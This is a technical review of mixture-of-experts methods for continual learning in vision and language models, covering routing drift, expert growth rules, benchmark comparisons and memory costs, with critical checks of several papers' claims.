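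Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on drift, which they measure for each class as the sum of the absolute changes in its routing weights. The total drift is at most $\sqrt{2N\xi}$, where $N$ is the number of old classes and $\xi$ is the value of the alignment loss, weighted over the layers. If 100 classes each contribute 0.05 to the loss, the bound allows an average drift of 0.32 per class, although the actual drift in this example would be 0.10. The guarantee covers only the artificial tokens, not real images. When lower layers change, the tokens that reach the upper routers also change, and the stored statistics slowly go out of date.

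Alignment alone could leave the new experts underused, so StaR-MoE adds a load penalty on the current task's images. With $L_j$ as the load of expert $j$ and $\bar L$ as the average load over all $E$ experts, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{load}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j} \frac{\max(L_j - \bar L,\, 0)^2}{\bar L^2}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. For loads of 30, 20 and 10, only the first expert incurs a penalty. The paper presents this one-sided form as leaving room for uneven use. That is only partly right. If no expert is above the average, none can be below it either, so the penalty reaches zero only when all the loads are equal, exactly as an ordinary balancing loss would. What the one-sided form changes is which experts feel the pressure.

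An ablation on ten-task streams separates the two parts:

| Version | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.20% | 57.87% |
| Load penalty only | 76.18% | 59.12% |
| Alignment only | 78.62% | 59.71% |
| Both | 79.43% | 61.75% |

Most of StaR-MoE's gain on ImageNet-R came from alignment. On ImageNet-A, alignment and the other component together added 3.9 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. StaR-MoE gives alignment more weight in layers where the current loss is most sensitive to the router, but this added only 0.6 points over equal weights on ImageNet-A.

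StaR-MoE beat SEMA by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on ImageNet-R, 3.7 on ImageNet-A and 5.7 on VTAB. Stable routing accounts for only part of this gain, because StaR-MoE also adds an expert for every task. When Guo and colleagues combined StaR-MoE's losses with SEMA's expansion rule, the system used 25% fewer experts on ImageNet-A than the usual StaR-MoE and scored 58.92%, only 0.9 points above SEMA. On VTAB it used 30% fewer and still beat SEMA by 4.1 points. The gains also depend on the backbone. With one trained without labels, StaR-MoE beat SEMA by 5.6 points on ImageNet-R, but it beat SD-LoRA, another method that adds adapters, by only 0.6.

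The stored statistics are small compared with images, but they still take up memory. For the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, the means and variances in six layers come to about 1.8 million numbers, nearly as many as the 1.88 million parameters that StaR-MoE trains.

### Blocking the updates that would cause drift

*Spectral Mixture-of-Experts for Continual Learning* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives CLIP a fixed pool of 32 experts and never adds more. Four are active for each input, and the system restricts how the router and the experts can change.

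A linear router gives an old input $x$ the same scores after an update $\Delta W$ if $x\,\Delta W = 0$. The system therefore stores a matrix that summarises the old inputs, uses it to find the directions in which those inputs are close to zero, and keeps only the part of each router update that lies in those directions. If all old inputs lay along the first of two axes, an update of (3, 4) to an expert's router column would become (0, 4), which would leave the old scores unchanged. Each task uses up some of these directions, so the router has less room to learn as tasks accumulate.

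The system writes each expert's weight update as a combination of frequencies, as in a Fourier transform, and gives each expert its own set of frequencies. This makes the updates of different experts orthogonal. Yin and colleagues present this as removing interference at its source, but orthogonal updates can still interfere when applied to an input. For example, a 2×2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top left corner is orthogonal to one whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right. On the input (1, −1), their outputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel.

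A second projection favours expert updates that sum to zero when weighted by the old routing weights, so that old mixtures keep their output. It shrinks the rest of each update to 5% or less. This is hard to reconcile with the separate frequencies, because orthogonal updates cannot cancel each other. Their weighted sum is zero only if every expert with a non-zero weight is unchanged.

The projection still helps. On the 11 datasets used for MoE-Adapters, the full system reached 86.3% final accuracy. Accuracy was 84.0% without the router projection, 79.8% without the expert projection, and 80.2% without either. The expert projection may work simply because it slows changes to experts that old tasks relied on.

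The new system improves only slightly on earlier ones, as MoE-Adapters scored 85.0% and its successor MoE-Adapters++ scored 86.2%. But it trains 23.5 million parameters, compared with 59.8 million for MoE-Adapters. The paper says the model must choose among the classes of all datasets. However, its scores for CLIP without further training are identical to those in the earlier task-incremental test, so the model probably chose among the classes of one dataset at a time here too.

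### CaRE: choosing routers first and experts second

Most of these experiments stop at 20 tasks. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2026) introduces CaRE, a system for much longer task sequences, and OmniBenchmark-1K, a benchmark to test it. The benchmark has 1,000 classes from 21 broad areas such as birds, food and activities, with about 169,000 training images and 20,000 test images. It comes from a collection whose makers had removed images that overlap with common pre-training data.

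CaRE returns to the idea of one router per task. In every layer, each task gets three new parts, which CaRE freezes once the task is over: an adapter, a router, and a small classifier for the task's own classes, called a class perceptron. An image passes through a layer as follows:

1. Every class perceptron predicts a class, and CaRE computes the entropy of each prediction.
2. The two tasks with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions, supply the routers.
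3. Each of these routers picks three adapters and weights them.
4. CaRE adds up the outputs, together with that of a shared adapter that is always active.

The router of task 5 has outputs only for the first five adapters, so a sixth adapter cannot take weight from them. Drift can happen only in the choice of router, where a new class perceptron may give an old image a higher confidence score than the correct perceptron does. The final classifier scores classes by the angle between vectors and ignores their length, which keeps the scores of different tasks comparable.

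The next table gives final accuracy on OmniBenchmark-1K:

| Tasks | Classes per task | SEMA | APER | CaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 33.96% | 62.24% | 68.27% |
| 200 | 5 | 19.95% | 61.53% | 67.46% |
| 151 | 100, then 6 | 34.00% | 62.99% | 69.01% |

With 301 tasks (100 classes in the first, then three in each later task), CaRE still scored higher than all the methods it was compared with. SEMA scored 33.01%. APER scored 62.99%, the same as with 151 tasks, because it trains only on the first task, which was identical in both streams, and then averages features. The way the other 900 classes are divided therefore doesn't affect its result.

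SEMA's collapse would be expected if routing drifts as experts accumulate, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In an ablation that comes closer to doing so, Lou and colleagues replaced CaRE's separate routers and class perceptrons with one growing router like SEMA's, and accuracy over 100 tasks fell from 68.27% to 43.96%. So a learner that barely trains can beat a growing mixture by a wide margin if the mixture's routing isn't protected.

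CaRE's other design choices matter less. Selecting routers with autoencoders instead of entropy gave 64.35% accuracy, and selecting them by the highest class probability gave 65.21%. Using one router instead of two lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose from 64.12% with one adapter per router to 68.14% with two, and was no higher with 18 than with three.

CaRE's shared adapter improves performance by 0.4 points. CaRE trains this adapter on the first task and then blends in 0.1% of each later adapter. If it blends once per task, the first task still supplies about 90% of the shared adapter after 100 tasks.

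Identifying an image's task remains hard in the early layers. After 301 tasks, the two selected routers included the one for the image's own task 27.4% of the time in the third layer and 80.6% in the last. The last layer's rate had been 92.3% after ten tasks.

Comparing entropies can also favor tasks with fewer classes. The highest possible entropy is 1.10 for three classes and 4.61 for 100. Suppose the first task has 100 classes, and its perceptron gives the right class a probability of 80% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. Its entropy is 1.42, so a three-class perceptron that gives all its classes equal probability would be chosen instead. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would be an easy correction, but Lou and colleagues don't report trying it.

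CaRE's adapters grow linearly with the number of tasks, but its routers together grow quadratically, because each new router has an output for every adapter so far. The paper describes CaRE's growth as linear. By the published dimensions, the routers account for about 47 million of the 91 million parameters that CaRE adds over 100 tasks. After 301 tasks, they would have about 419 million, five times as many as the backbone.

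### How close a better prototype classifier comes

SimpleCIL and APER are not the best that prototypes can do. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, noticed that the averages of different classes often point in similar directions, so an image is nearly as close to a wrong class as to the right one. Their method corrects for this with two running sums. For each image it computes a feature vector $h$, adds $h$ to the total $c_y$ of the image's class, and adds the matrix $h h^\top$ to a total $G$ for all classes. The score of class $y$ for a new image is

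$$s_y = h^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse discounts the directions that all classes have in common. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so the same images give the same $G$ and $c_y$ however the stream is arranged.

RanPAC also trains an adapter on the first task and then freezes it, as APER does. It expands the backbone's 768 features to 10,000 by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix and applying a nonlinear function, which creates combinations of features that a linear score can use. On ImageNet-R, plain class averages reached 61.2% accuracy. Adding the first-task adapter raised this to 70.1%, adding the matrix $G$ raised it to 73.9%, and adding the random features raised it to 77.9%.

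The papers on SEMA, StaR-MoE and CaRE omit RanPAC from their main comparisons, even though Dong Gong is an author of both RanPAC and SEMA. The table compares the published results for ten tasks (five on VTAB). The second and fourth rows come from Guo and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, RanPAC paper | 83.4% | 61.2% | 49.3% | 88.4% |
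| Class averages, StaR-MoE paper | 76.21% | 61.28% | 49.44% | 83.61% |
| RanPAC | 92.2% | 77.9% | 62.4% | 92.2% |
| SEMA | 86.85% | 78.00% | 58.06% | 88.12% |
| StaR-MoE | 88.78% | 79.43% | 61.75% | 93.79% |
| CaRE | 92.46% | 80.53% | 64.78% | 93.80% |

The first two rows show how closely the set-ups agree. Class averages differ by seven points on CIFAR-100 and five on VTAB, so those columns are little help in comparing the methods. The set-ups agree almost exactly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On those two datasets, RanPAC ties with SEMA on one and beats it by four points on the other, and is about level with StaR-MoE. CaRE beats RanPAC by roughly two and a half points on both. That lead probably isn't due to a better backbone, since APER scored lower on ImageNet-R with CaRE's version of the backbone than with StaR-MoE's.

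Experts should help most when later tasks look unlike the first, because RanPAC adapts its features only once, on the first task. The VTAB results fit this expectation, since the first-task adapter did not improve RanPAC's accuracy there. Every method in the table also leaves room for improvement. Fine-tuning the whole backbone on all the data at once reached much higher accuracy, with 86.6% on ImageNet-R and 70.8% on ImageNet-A.

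To keep learning, RanPAC must store $G$, which has 100 million entries, more than the backbone has parameters. But $G$ doesn't grow with the number of tasks, and after the first task RanPAC doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins. This makes it the natural method to compare with CaRE on 301 tasks, but Lou and colleagues did not include that comparison.

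## How are experts added to language models?

The class averages that compete well with expert systems in vision have no direct counterpart in language models, because a language model writes its answer instead of picking a class. Routing is otherwise easier than in vision, because the prompt usually contains an instruction that reveals the task. A misrouted question can also still get a good answer, since every expert modifies the same pre-trained model.

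If the model is already a mixture of experts, designers can add more full-size experts to its layers. Mixtral 8×7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The six unused experts in each layer hold 34 billion parameters in total across the model, so adding one expert to every layer would add about 5.7 billion. If the model isn't a mixture of experts, designers attach LoRA experts, which may have only about 4 million parameters each across the whole model.

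### Full-size experts for models that already have them

Lifelong-MoE (2023) trains new experts on new data and freezes the existing ones, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLaVA-CMoE*. This applies the approach of progressive networks inside the layers of a language model. But freezing the existing experts doesn't by itself stop routing drift.

*LEGO*, a 2026 paper, pushes the router to send tokens from the new domain to the new experts. Without this push, a new expert might never start learning. For example, if two old experts score 2 and 1 on a token and the new expert scores 0, the new expert doesn't run under top-2 selection and gets no gradient from that token. LEGO also keeps the weights of the existing experts close to their values in the previous checkpoint, whereas Lifelong-MoE freezes them.

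In LEGO's experiments, this combination consistently improved the trade-off between learning a new domain and keeping earlier abilities. It is meant to confine new learning to new parameters, but a new domain also contains familiar material, such as the ordinary words and grammar in a medical text. If the pressure to use new experts affects this material too, the router may also start sending the same words to those experts in old texts.

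The evidence is less clear on how badly existing mixtures forget when they simply continue training. LEGO is motivated by the claim that gradients from the new domain overwrite the trained router, but Thérien's finding that routers are robust suggests otherwise. Both could be right if the damage depends on how much the new data differ from the old.

Experiments with LoRA experts suggest that a mixture by itself gives little protection against forgetting. *On Token's Dilemma* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CoIN, a sequence of eight tasks for models that answer questions about images. A single LoRA adapter trained on these tasks in turn ended with an average accuracy of 41.79% and backward transfer of −23.12. A fixed set of LoRA experts, all trained on every task, reached 43.93% and −22.18. *Grow-on-Demand* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit on TRACE,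 a sequence of eight text tasks. A mixture raised the final average from 23.1 to 35.6, but earlier tasks still lost 16.9 points on average.

### Growing when the router prefers unfrozen experts

The LoRA systems below all train on one announced task at a time, so their training is not task-free. At inference, they choose experts without a task label.

GoD-MoE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, starts with four LoRA experts on the query and value matrices of each attention layer in LLaMA-2-7B, and runs two per token. After the first task, it freezes the two most-used experts in each layer. Each later task can freeze at most one more expert.

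When a new task arrives, a detector runs the current model on 1% of the training data, or 50 examples on TRACE, and records how often the router uses each expert. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of the two most-used frozen experts, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of the two most-used trainable ones. The detector compares three sums:

| Sum | Interpretation | Experts added |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2$ | the frozen experts suit the task | 0 |
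| $f_1 + t_1$ | they suit it partly | 1 |
| $t_1 + t_2$ | they suit it poorly | 2 |

If the frozen experts have shares of 0.40 and 0.25 and the trainable ones have 0.20 and 0.15, the two frozen experts sum to 0.65, the top expert of each kind to 0.60, and the two trainable experts to 0.35. The frozen pair has the largest sum, so GoD-MoE adds no experts. The detector repeats the test with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and subtracts the standard deviation from each pattern's average score. Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper confidence bound, but subtracting the deviation gives a lower bound, which favours patterns with steadier scores.

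Apart from this correction, the detector adds no expert if the two most-used experts are both frozen, two if both are trainable, and one if only one of them is frozen. Oddly, this means it adds the most experts when the router already uses trainable ones most. It also measures how much the router uses each expert rather than how well the expert performs, and the router can rely heavily on a frozen expert for a task that the expert handles badly.

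At test time, GoD-MoE compares the input's final-layer vector with the average vector of each learned task and uses the routing of the closest task. The next table gives its results on TRACE. The average scores in the table combine accuracy with measures of text similarity.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 23.1 | −25.4 |
| LoRA experts without growth or freezing | 35.6 | −16.9 |
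| O-LoRA, which keeps the tasks' updates orthogonal | 41.2 | −6.2 |
| PMoE, which replays old data | 51.1 | +12.2 |
| GoD-MoE | 55.7 | −3.6 |
| GoD-MoE, always adding an expert | 56.1 | −3.5 |
| Training on all tasks together | 58.4 | – |

PMoE's positive backward transfer partly reflects weak initial learning. Its average just after each task was only 38.9, compared with 59.3 for GoD-MoE.

Freezing and the choice of a task's routing probably explain most of GoD-MoE's 20-point lead over the ordinary mixture. The detector doesn't explain it, because always adding an expert worked slightly better, but it does keep the model smaller. GoD-MoE had seven experts after four tasks, then added none for science questions or the two arithmetic tasks and two for German text simplification. Zhang and colleagues report a 35% saving in trainable parameters, but this counts only parameters that were trainable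 during the last task, and the frozen experts also take up memory.

### Testing a layer with a trial expert

Zhao, Wang and colleagues object to growth rules based on shifts in expert use, because a shift may show only that a task prefers different experts, and not that the model lacks knowledge. Their system, LLaVA-CMoE, lets a new expert learn before deciding whether the layer needs one:

1. It copies the model and adds a trial expert, or probe, to every layer.
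2. It trains only the probes and their new router parameters on a sample of the new task.
3. On a second sample, it measures how often each layer's router chooses the probe.
4. It adds permanent experts only to layers where the probe's frequency exceeds $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the frequencies of all experts in the layer, including the probe.

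This is a better test than GoD-MoE's because the new expert can compete with the old ones, but the threshold is less convincing. Suppose the router chooses each of four old experts 15% of the time and the probe 40%. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation 10%, so the probe is two standard deviations above the mean. The same is true if the router chooses each old expert 19.9% of the time and the probe 20.4%, although it then chooses the probe only slightly more often than the others. With $\alpha = 1$, LLaVA-CMoE would expand the layer in both cases. With $\alpha = 2$, it would never expand a layer with four old experts, because one value out of five cannot be more than two standard deviations above their mean. A minimum frequency for the probe would avoid both problems.

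LLaVA-CMoE gives each task its own router, so training on later tasks cannot change earlier routers. To choose a router, it trains a variational autoencoder for each task on the pre-trained model's features for the last token of the prompt. At test time, it compares each autoencoder's reconstruction error on the input with that autoencoder's usual error on its own task. This is close to Expert Gate, but it corrects for differences in how accurately the autoencoders normally reconstruct their own data.

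On CoIN, LLaVA-CMoE averaged 62.81% accuracy when tested on each task just after learning it, compared with 62.10% for the same model fine-tuned without experts. By the end of the sequence, that baseline had fallen to 44.24%, while LLaVA-CMoE stayed close to its initial accuracy. Keeping a router for every task seems to protect old skills well on CoIN, although its eight tasks differ enough to make choosing a router fairly easy. One involves identifying objects in ordinary photographs, and another involves answering questions about the text on book covers.

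### Discarding the trial expert

*CP-MoE* (Liu, Nguyen and Salim, 2026) also trains a temporary expert on each new task but never adds it to the model. It keeps a fixed pool of eight LoRA experts for text tasks, or four for questions about images, and uses the temporary expert to decide which parts of the pool to protect.

The temporary expert trains on 10,000 tokens while the rest of the model stays frozen. CP-MoE records how much each of its parameters helped to reduce the loss:

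$$\omega_k = \sum_s -g_{s,k}\,\Delta\phi_{s,k}$$

Here $g_{s,k}$ is the gradient of the loss for parameter $k$ at step $s$, and $\Delta\phi_{s,k}$ is how far the parameter moved. If the gradient is −2 and the parameter moves by 0.1, the step adds 0.2 to its importance. CP-MoE divides the total by the square of the parameter's overall movement, plus a small constant. It then transfers the result to the matching parameter in each permanent expert, giving more weight to experts whose outputs resemble the temporary expert's. During later tasks, a penalty limits changes to the important parameters.

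Matching parameters by position is questionable for LoRA. An adapter adds the product $BA$, and swapping two rows of $A$ together with the corresponding columns of $B$ leaves this product unchanged. The first row in one adapter doesn't necessarily have the same function as the first row in another, so part of the protection may apply to the wrong parameters. Shuffling the rows and columns before the transfer would test whether their positions matter.

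CP-MoE also uses the same similarity measure in routing, by adding $0.2\,h_i$ to the router's score for expert $i$, where $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. This changes the odds between two experts by a factor of at most $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so it can change which expert is chosen only when their scores are close.

An ablation on eight tasks from SuperNI, a collection of text tasks with written instructions, is consistent with this estimate. Adding the protection penalty raised average performance from 48.49 to 50.37 and reduced forgetting from 2.28 to 0.76. Adding the routing bias raised average performance by another 0.58 points, which is within the variation between random seeds, while forgetting rose to 0.86.

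Liu and colleagues compared CP-MoE with several LoRA methods on Llama-2-7B, using two task orders. CP-MoE beat the best competitor on the first order, O-LoRA, by 50.84 to 50.12, but lost to GainLoRA on the second by 50.56 to 51.54. They attribute part of GainLoRA's lead to the scoring and the instruction format. CP-MoE had a clearer advantage on seven tasks the model had never trained on, scoring about 35.9 in both orders, compared with 33.8 and 33.6 for the best competitor. This is good evidence that sharing experts can help with new tasks.

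On VQA v2, a set of ten types of questions about images, CP-MoE reached 62.30% accuracy with 0.35 points of forgetting. CL-MoE, an earlier mixture that Liu and colleagues ran in the same set-up, reached 60.77% with 1.77 points of forgetting. A fixed pool of experts can therefore work over eight or ten tasks, but neither test shows how many tasks would exceed its capacity.

Removing load balancing from CP-MoE lowered its average performance on the first SuperNI order from 50.84 to 45.97. LoRA experts normally start with no effect on the output, so they may need some pressure to become different from one another, as the experts in Li and colleagues' theory do.

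### Choosing which tokens train the new experts

LLaVA-DyMoE, the system in *On Token's Dilemma*, adds new LoRA experts for every task and trains only these and their router parameters. Routing drift can still occur, and Zhao, Li and colleagues traced it to individual tokens. They trained a model on ScienceQA (science questions) and then on TextVQA (questions about text in images). During the second task, they divided the tokens into three groups by whether the router scored the new experts higher, the old experts higher, or both about the same.

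Training the new experts only on tokens that clearly preferred them was enough to learn the second task and caused little forgetting. Training them only on ambiguous tokens taught the model little and still damaged the first task. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue that tokens that preferred the old experts are harmful too, but the evidence for this is weak. Blocking those tokens left forgetting about the same as in ordinary training, but should have reduced it if they were an important cause.

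LLaVA-DyMoE uses these findings in training. Let $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ be the highest router scores among the old and new experts. The system calculates

$$D = \frac{|c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}|}{\max(|c_{\text{new}}|, |c_{\text{old}}|)}$$

leaving out a small constant in the denominator. A token goes to the new experts only if $c_{\text{new}}$ is higher and $D$ is above a threshold, 0.2 in the main experiments. All other tokens go to the old experts, which are frozen. With scores of 2.0 for the old group and 2.3 for the new one, $D$ is 0.13 and the token goes to the old experts. If the new group scores 3.0, $D$ is 0.33 and the token trains the new experts. At test time, the system drops this rule and routes normally.

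Adding 10 to every score changes $D$ but not the softmax weights. Scores of 2 and 3 count as a clear preference, but scores of 12 and 13 give a $D$ of 0.08, which counts as ambiguous. Using the plain difference between the scores would avoid this flaw.

Two extra losses support the rule. One penalises the product of the total weights on the old and new groups, which encourages the router to choose one group or the other. The other encourages the use of new experts when no old expert is strongly active. The next table shows the effect of each addition on CoIN:

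| Version | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New experts for every task | 49.68% | −16.67 |
| With load balancing | 50.76% | −15.44 |
| With the token rule as well | 54.44% | −7.04 |
| With the loss against mixing groups | 55.18% | −6.83 |
| With the loss that encourages new experts | 57.03% | −4.67 |

The first row is a fair baseline because it also adds experts for every task. Most of the reduction in forgetting came from the token rule, but accuracy improved unevenly. ImageNet classification accuracy rose from 68.42% to 95.80%, accounting for nearly half of the average improvement, while accuracy on the general image questions in GQA and VQAv2 rose by less than a point each.

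### Splitting experts into shared and private blocks

The other systems use whole LoRA adapters as experts. SETA, which Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Split-on-Share*, instead builds each expert from small blocks of the model's own weight matrices. For each task, the first version worked as follows:

1. **Score the blocks.** SETA divides the weight matrices into blocks of 256 × 256 and runs a short warm-up on the new task. A block's score is the average absolute gradient of its weights.
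2. **Select the most important ones.** About 95% of the largest gradients fell in the value matrices, which determine the content that attention passes on. SETA therefore selects blocks only there, 980 or 1,280 in the main comparisons.
3. **Find the overlap.** In each layer, it compares the new task's blocks with those of the previous expert. Blocks that both tasks selected are candidates for a shared expert.
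4. **Apply two size thresholds.** If the overlap is below the first threshold, SETA treats it as a coincidence and leaves those blocks with the old expert. If the old expert's remaining part is below the second threshold, those blocks join the shared expert too.
5. **Freeze and train.** The old expert's private blocks stay frozen, while the new task trains the shared blocks and its own private ones.

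Suppose the old expert has 30 blocks in a layer and the new task selects 28, of which 12 overlap. With both thresholds at 5, the shared expert gets 12 blocks, the old expert keeps 18 and the new one gets 16. If only three blocks overlapped, SETA would share none. If 27 overlapped, the old expert's remaining three blocks would also become shared, although the new task didn't select them. The second threshold avoids tiny experts by making some private blocks trainable again.

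A penalty limits changes to shared blocks:

$$\lambda \sum_{j} n_j \lVert \Delta W_j - \Delta W_j^* \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_j$ is the update stored in shared block $j$, $\Delta W_j^*$ is its value before the current task, and $n_j$ is the number of tasks that share it. The same change is therefore penalized 2.5 times as much in a block shared by five tasks as in one shared by two.

With the softmax router of the first version, splitting an expert immediately changes the model's behaviour, although both parts inherit the expert's router weights, which should prevent this. If a layer has one expert, the softmax gives it a weight of 1. After the split, the two parts have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Since each part holds different blocks of the old update, every block now acts at half strength.

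A later version of the paper, *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026), solves this problem by giving every expert its own sigmoid gate. An expert with a score of 2 has a gate value of 0.88, and if the expert is split, both parts keep this value. Adding an expert therefore no longer reduces the weights of the others. The new expert can still disturb the model's output on old inputs, because its output is added to that of the other experts and nothing in the new task's training closes its gate on old data.

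The revision also shares blocks more cautiously. An overlap qualifies only if the old update and the new task's gradient involve similar input directions and a small step along the old update would reduce the new loss. A single minimum size for all parts replaces the two thresholds, and the penalty on a shared expert increases as the expert drifts.

### What SETA gains

The first version of SETA was tested with LLaMA-2-7B on six text tasks. Its final average was 30.47%, compared with 27.32% for I-LoRA, which maintains a fast-learning and a slow-learning adapter. The paper reports that SETA trains 6.34 million parameters on the first task, or 0.98% of the model. These figures are inconsistent because 0.98% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters is about 66 million. The percentage is more plausible, because 980 blocks contain 64 million weights. SETA would then train about eight times as many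 parameters as I-LoRA, which trains 8.39 million, whereas the paper reports that SETA trains slightly fewer.

Siddika and colleagues tested the revised version on the eight TRACE tasks with three models. The strongest competing method, MoE-CL, gives each task its own LoRA expert and adds one that all tasks share.

| Model | MoE-CL, final average | SETA, final average | MoE-CL, backward transfer | SETA, backward transfer |
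|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.31 | 48.39 | −6.32 | −1.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 46.61 | 47.90 | −4.55 | −2.20 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53.08 | 54.73 | −4.69 | −1.28 |

The reduction in forgetting is clear, but the differences in final performance are small given that the tests used only two random seeds. The frozen Qwen3-4B scored 46.55 with only examples in its prompt, and training on all eight tasks with SETA added less than two points. Continual-learning papers on language models should include this baseline more often.

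Low forgetting also doesn't guarantee the best final model. GoD-MoE forgot more than SETA but still scored higher on TRACE, 55.7 compared with 47.90, using the same LLaMA-2-7B backbone. Most of the gap came from how much the systems learned initially, since GoD-MoE averaged 59.3 just after each task and SETA averaged 49.8. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the training settings differed and the scoring may have differed too.

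The gates worked well on TRACE. With Qwen3-4B, SETA scored 49.16 in one run without the task's identity and 49.21 with it. The task-specific instructions in the prompts may partly explain why the difference was so small. Keeping only the expert with the highest gate value reduced the score to 32.53, so the experts evidently work together, as SEMA's adapters do in vision.

The evidence for sharing is much weaker. When Siddika and colleagues removed the shared experts, the final average rose from 49.16 to 51.70. They conclude that this single run doesn't show a benefit from sharing. With a larger budget of blocks, SETA formed no shared experts. Its low forgetting therefore probably comes from giving each task its own frozen blocks, which is the older and simpler part of the design.

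### Does SETA grow logarithmically?

In the first version of their paper, Siddika and colleagues claimed that SETA's capacity grows in proportion to $\log T$ for $T$ tasks, but they did not derive this from the algorithm. Their evidence was a plot over six tasks, in which SETA ended with 53.6% fewer blocks than separate experts would need. Six points are too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from many other curves that flatten.

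The number of blocks used would have to level off eventually even if the tasks had nothing in common, because the value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B contain only 8,192 blocks of this size. If six tasks each picked 1,280 blocks at random, they would cover about 5,240 different blocks instead of 7,680, a reduction of 32%. With 980 blocks per task, the reduction would be 26%. Chance overlap could therefore explain roughly half of the published saving.

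In the revised paper, Siddika and colleagues no longer claim that the stored experts grow logarithmically and describe the growth as almost linear. After eight tasks on Qwen3-4B, SETA had selected 2,517 different block positions, less than half the number it would need without overlap. But tasks that select the same position usually store separate copies, because few overlaps pass both the tests and the size rule. The experts therefore held 5,115 blocks, compared with 5,223 without any sharing. Across the three models, sharing reduced the number of stored blocks by between 2% and 5%.

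## What does growth cost in memory, and would stored examples be a better use of it?

Most systems that add experts grow almost linearly with the number of tasks, as SETA did. The memory that holds an extra expert could instead hold old examples for replay, so a fair test gives expansion and replay the same total memory. Few papers on experts include such a test, and many count only part of the memory their systems use.

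### How fast the number of experts grows

The table compares three growth laws. The second row represents growth on demand and assumes, only for illustration, that the number of experts rises with the square root of the number of tasks. The third row gives the expected number of groups under a Dirichlet process prior, which is of order $\alpha \log N$ after $N$ examples. This row uses $\alpha = 1$ and 2,500 examples per task.

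| Growth law | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per task | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| On demand, square root | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Dirichlet process prior | 11 | 13 | 15 |

Progressive networks grow faster than all three, because their lateral weights increase quadratically.

Checking whether a task needs a new expert doesn't by itself make growth sub-linear. A system that adds an expert for every fourth task still grows linearly, at a quarter of the rate. Growth slows only if later tasks increasingly resemble earlier ones. SEMA finished 20 tasks on ImageNet-R with about 14 adapters instead of 60, but we can't tell from a single total whether its growth was slowing.

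Lee and colleagues cite the logarithmic law as a reason to expect limited growth in CN-DPM, but the law describes the prior, before the model has seen any data. With the tiny $\alpha$ they used on Split-MNIST, $\alpha \log N$ is practically zero, yet CN-DPM created five experts. They also note that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the number of experts should approach the number of real groups in the data, which is a better guide to growth. If 1,000 tasks all differ from one another, CN-DPM needs about 1,000 experts.

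If each expert is small, a network can learn more tasks before linear growth makes it too large. In MILE, the street-scene system of Muralidhara and colleagues, each LoRA expert adds 5% to the size of the segmentation model. The system is therefore 1.5 times the original size after ten tasks, six times after 100 and 51 times after 1,000. MILE's gate also needs a separate pre-trained network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has about 28 million parameters, roughly as many as seven experts.

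### What a parameter count leaves out

A growing system uses memory in several ways, and reducing one can increase another. The number of stored parameters determines the system's size on disk. The number of active parameters, the ones used on a given input, largely determines the amount of computation. Peak memory use during training determines what hardware the learner needs, and any stored data require additional memory.

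When each task adds a new adapter to a frozen backbone, the stored size rises with every task, but peak training memory hardly changes. With Adam and four-byte numbers, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes for the weight, its gradient and two running averages. Training a whole backbone of 100 million parameters therefore takes 1.6 GB, before counting the intermediate results for each batch. Freezing that backbone and training a 5-million-parameter adapter takes 0.48 GB.

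For TAME on Split-CIFAR-100, the published settings give these amounts:

| Quantity | Amount | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters after pruning | 9.02 million | 36 MB |
| Parameters active on one image | about 5.5 million | 22 MB |
| Experts before pruning | about 185 million | 740 MB |
| Stored images | up to 11,500 | 35 MB |

Zhu and colleagues keep 7,500 images for the selector and 200 for each of the 20 experts, a total equal to 23% of the training set. Their size comparison with other methods includes only the 9.02 million parameters, so it omits about half the memory the finished system needs. The pseudocode uses one random number to determine whether an image enters both stores, so nearly all of the experts' 4,000 images should also be among the selector's 7,500. Keeping a single copy of each image would reduce the store to about 23 MB.

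The parameter counts for SEMA and CPG have similar gaps. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single memory budget that covers different kinds of storage, such as raw images and features. It implements 19 algorithms in one library, and many lost considerable accuracy under stricter conditions that included this budget.

### What CN-DPM saves by sharing features

Experts trained separately all learn the same basic features. CN-DPM reduces this duplication by feeding the hidden features of earlier experts into each new one, through one-way connections like those in progressive networks. On Split-MNIST, the first expert's classifier has 64 units in each hidden layer, and each later expert adds only 16. Five experts need 524,000 parameters instead of 839,000, a saving of 38%, and accuracy is practically the same (93.23% against 93.30%).

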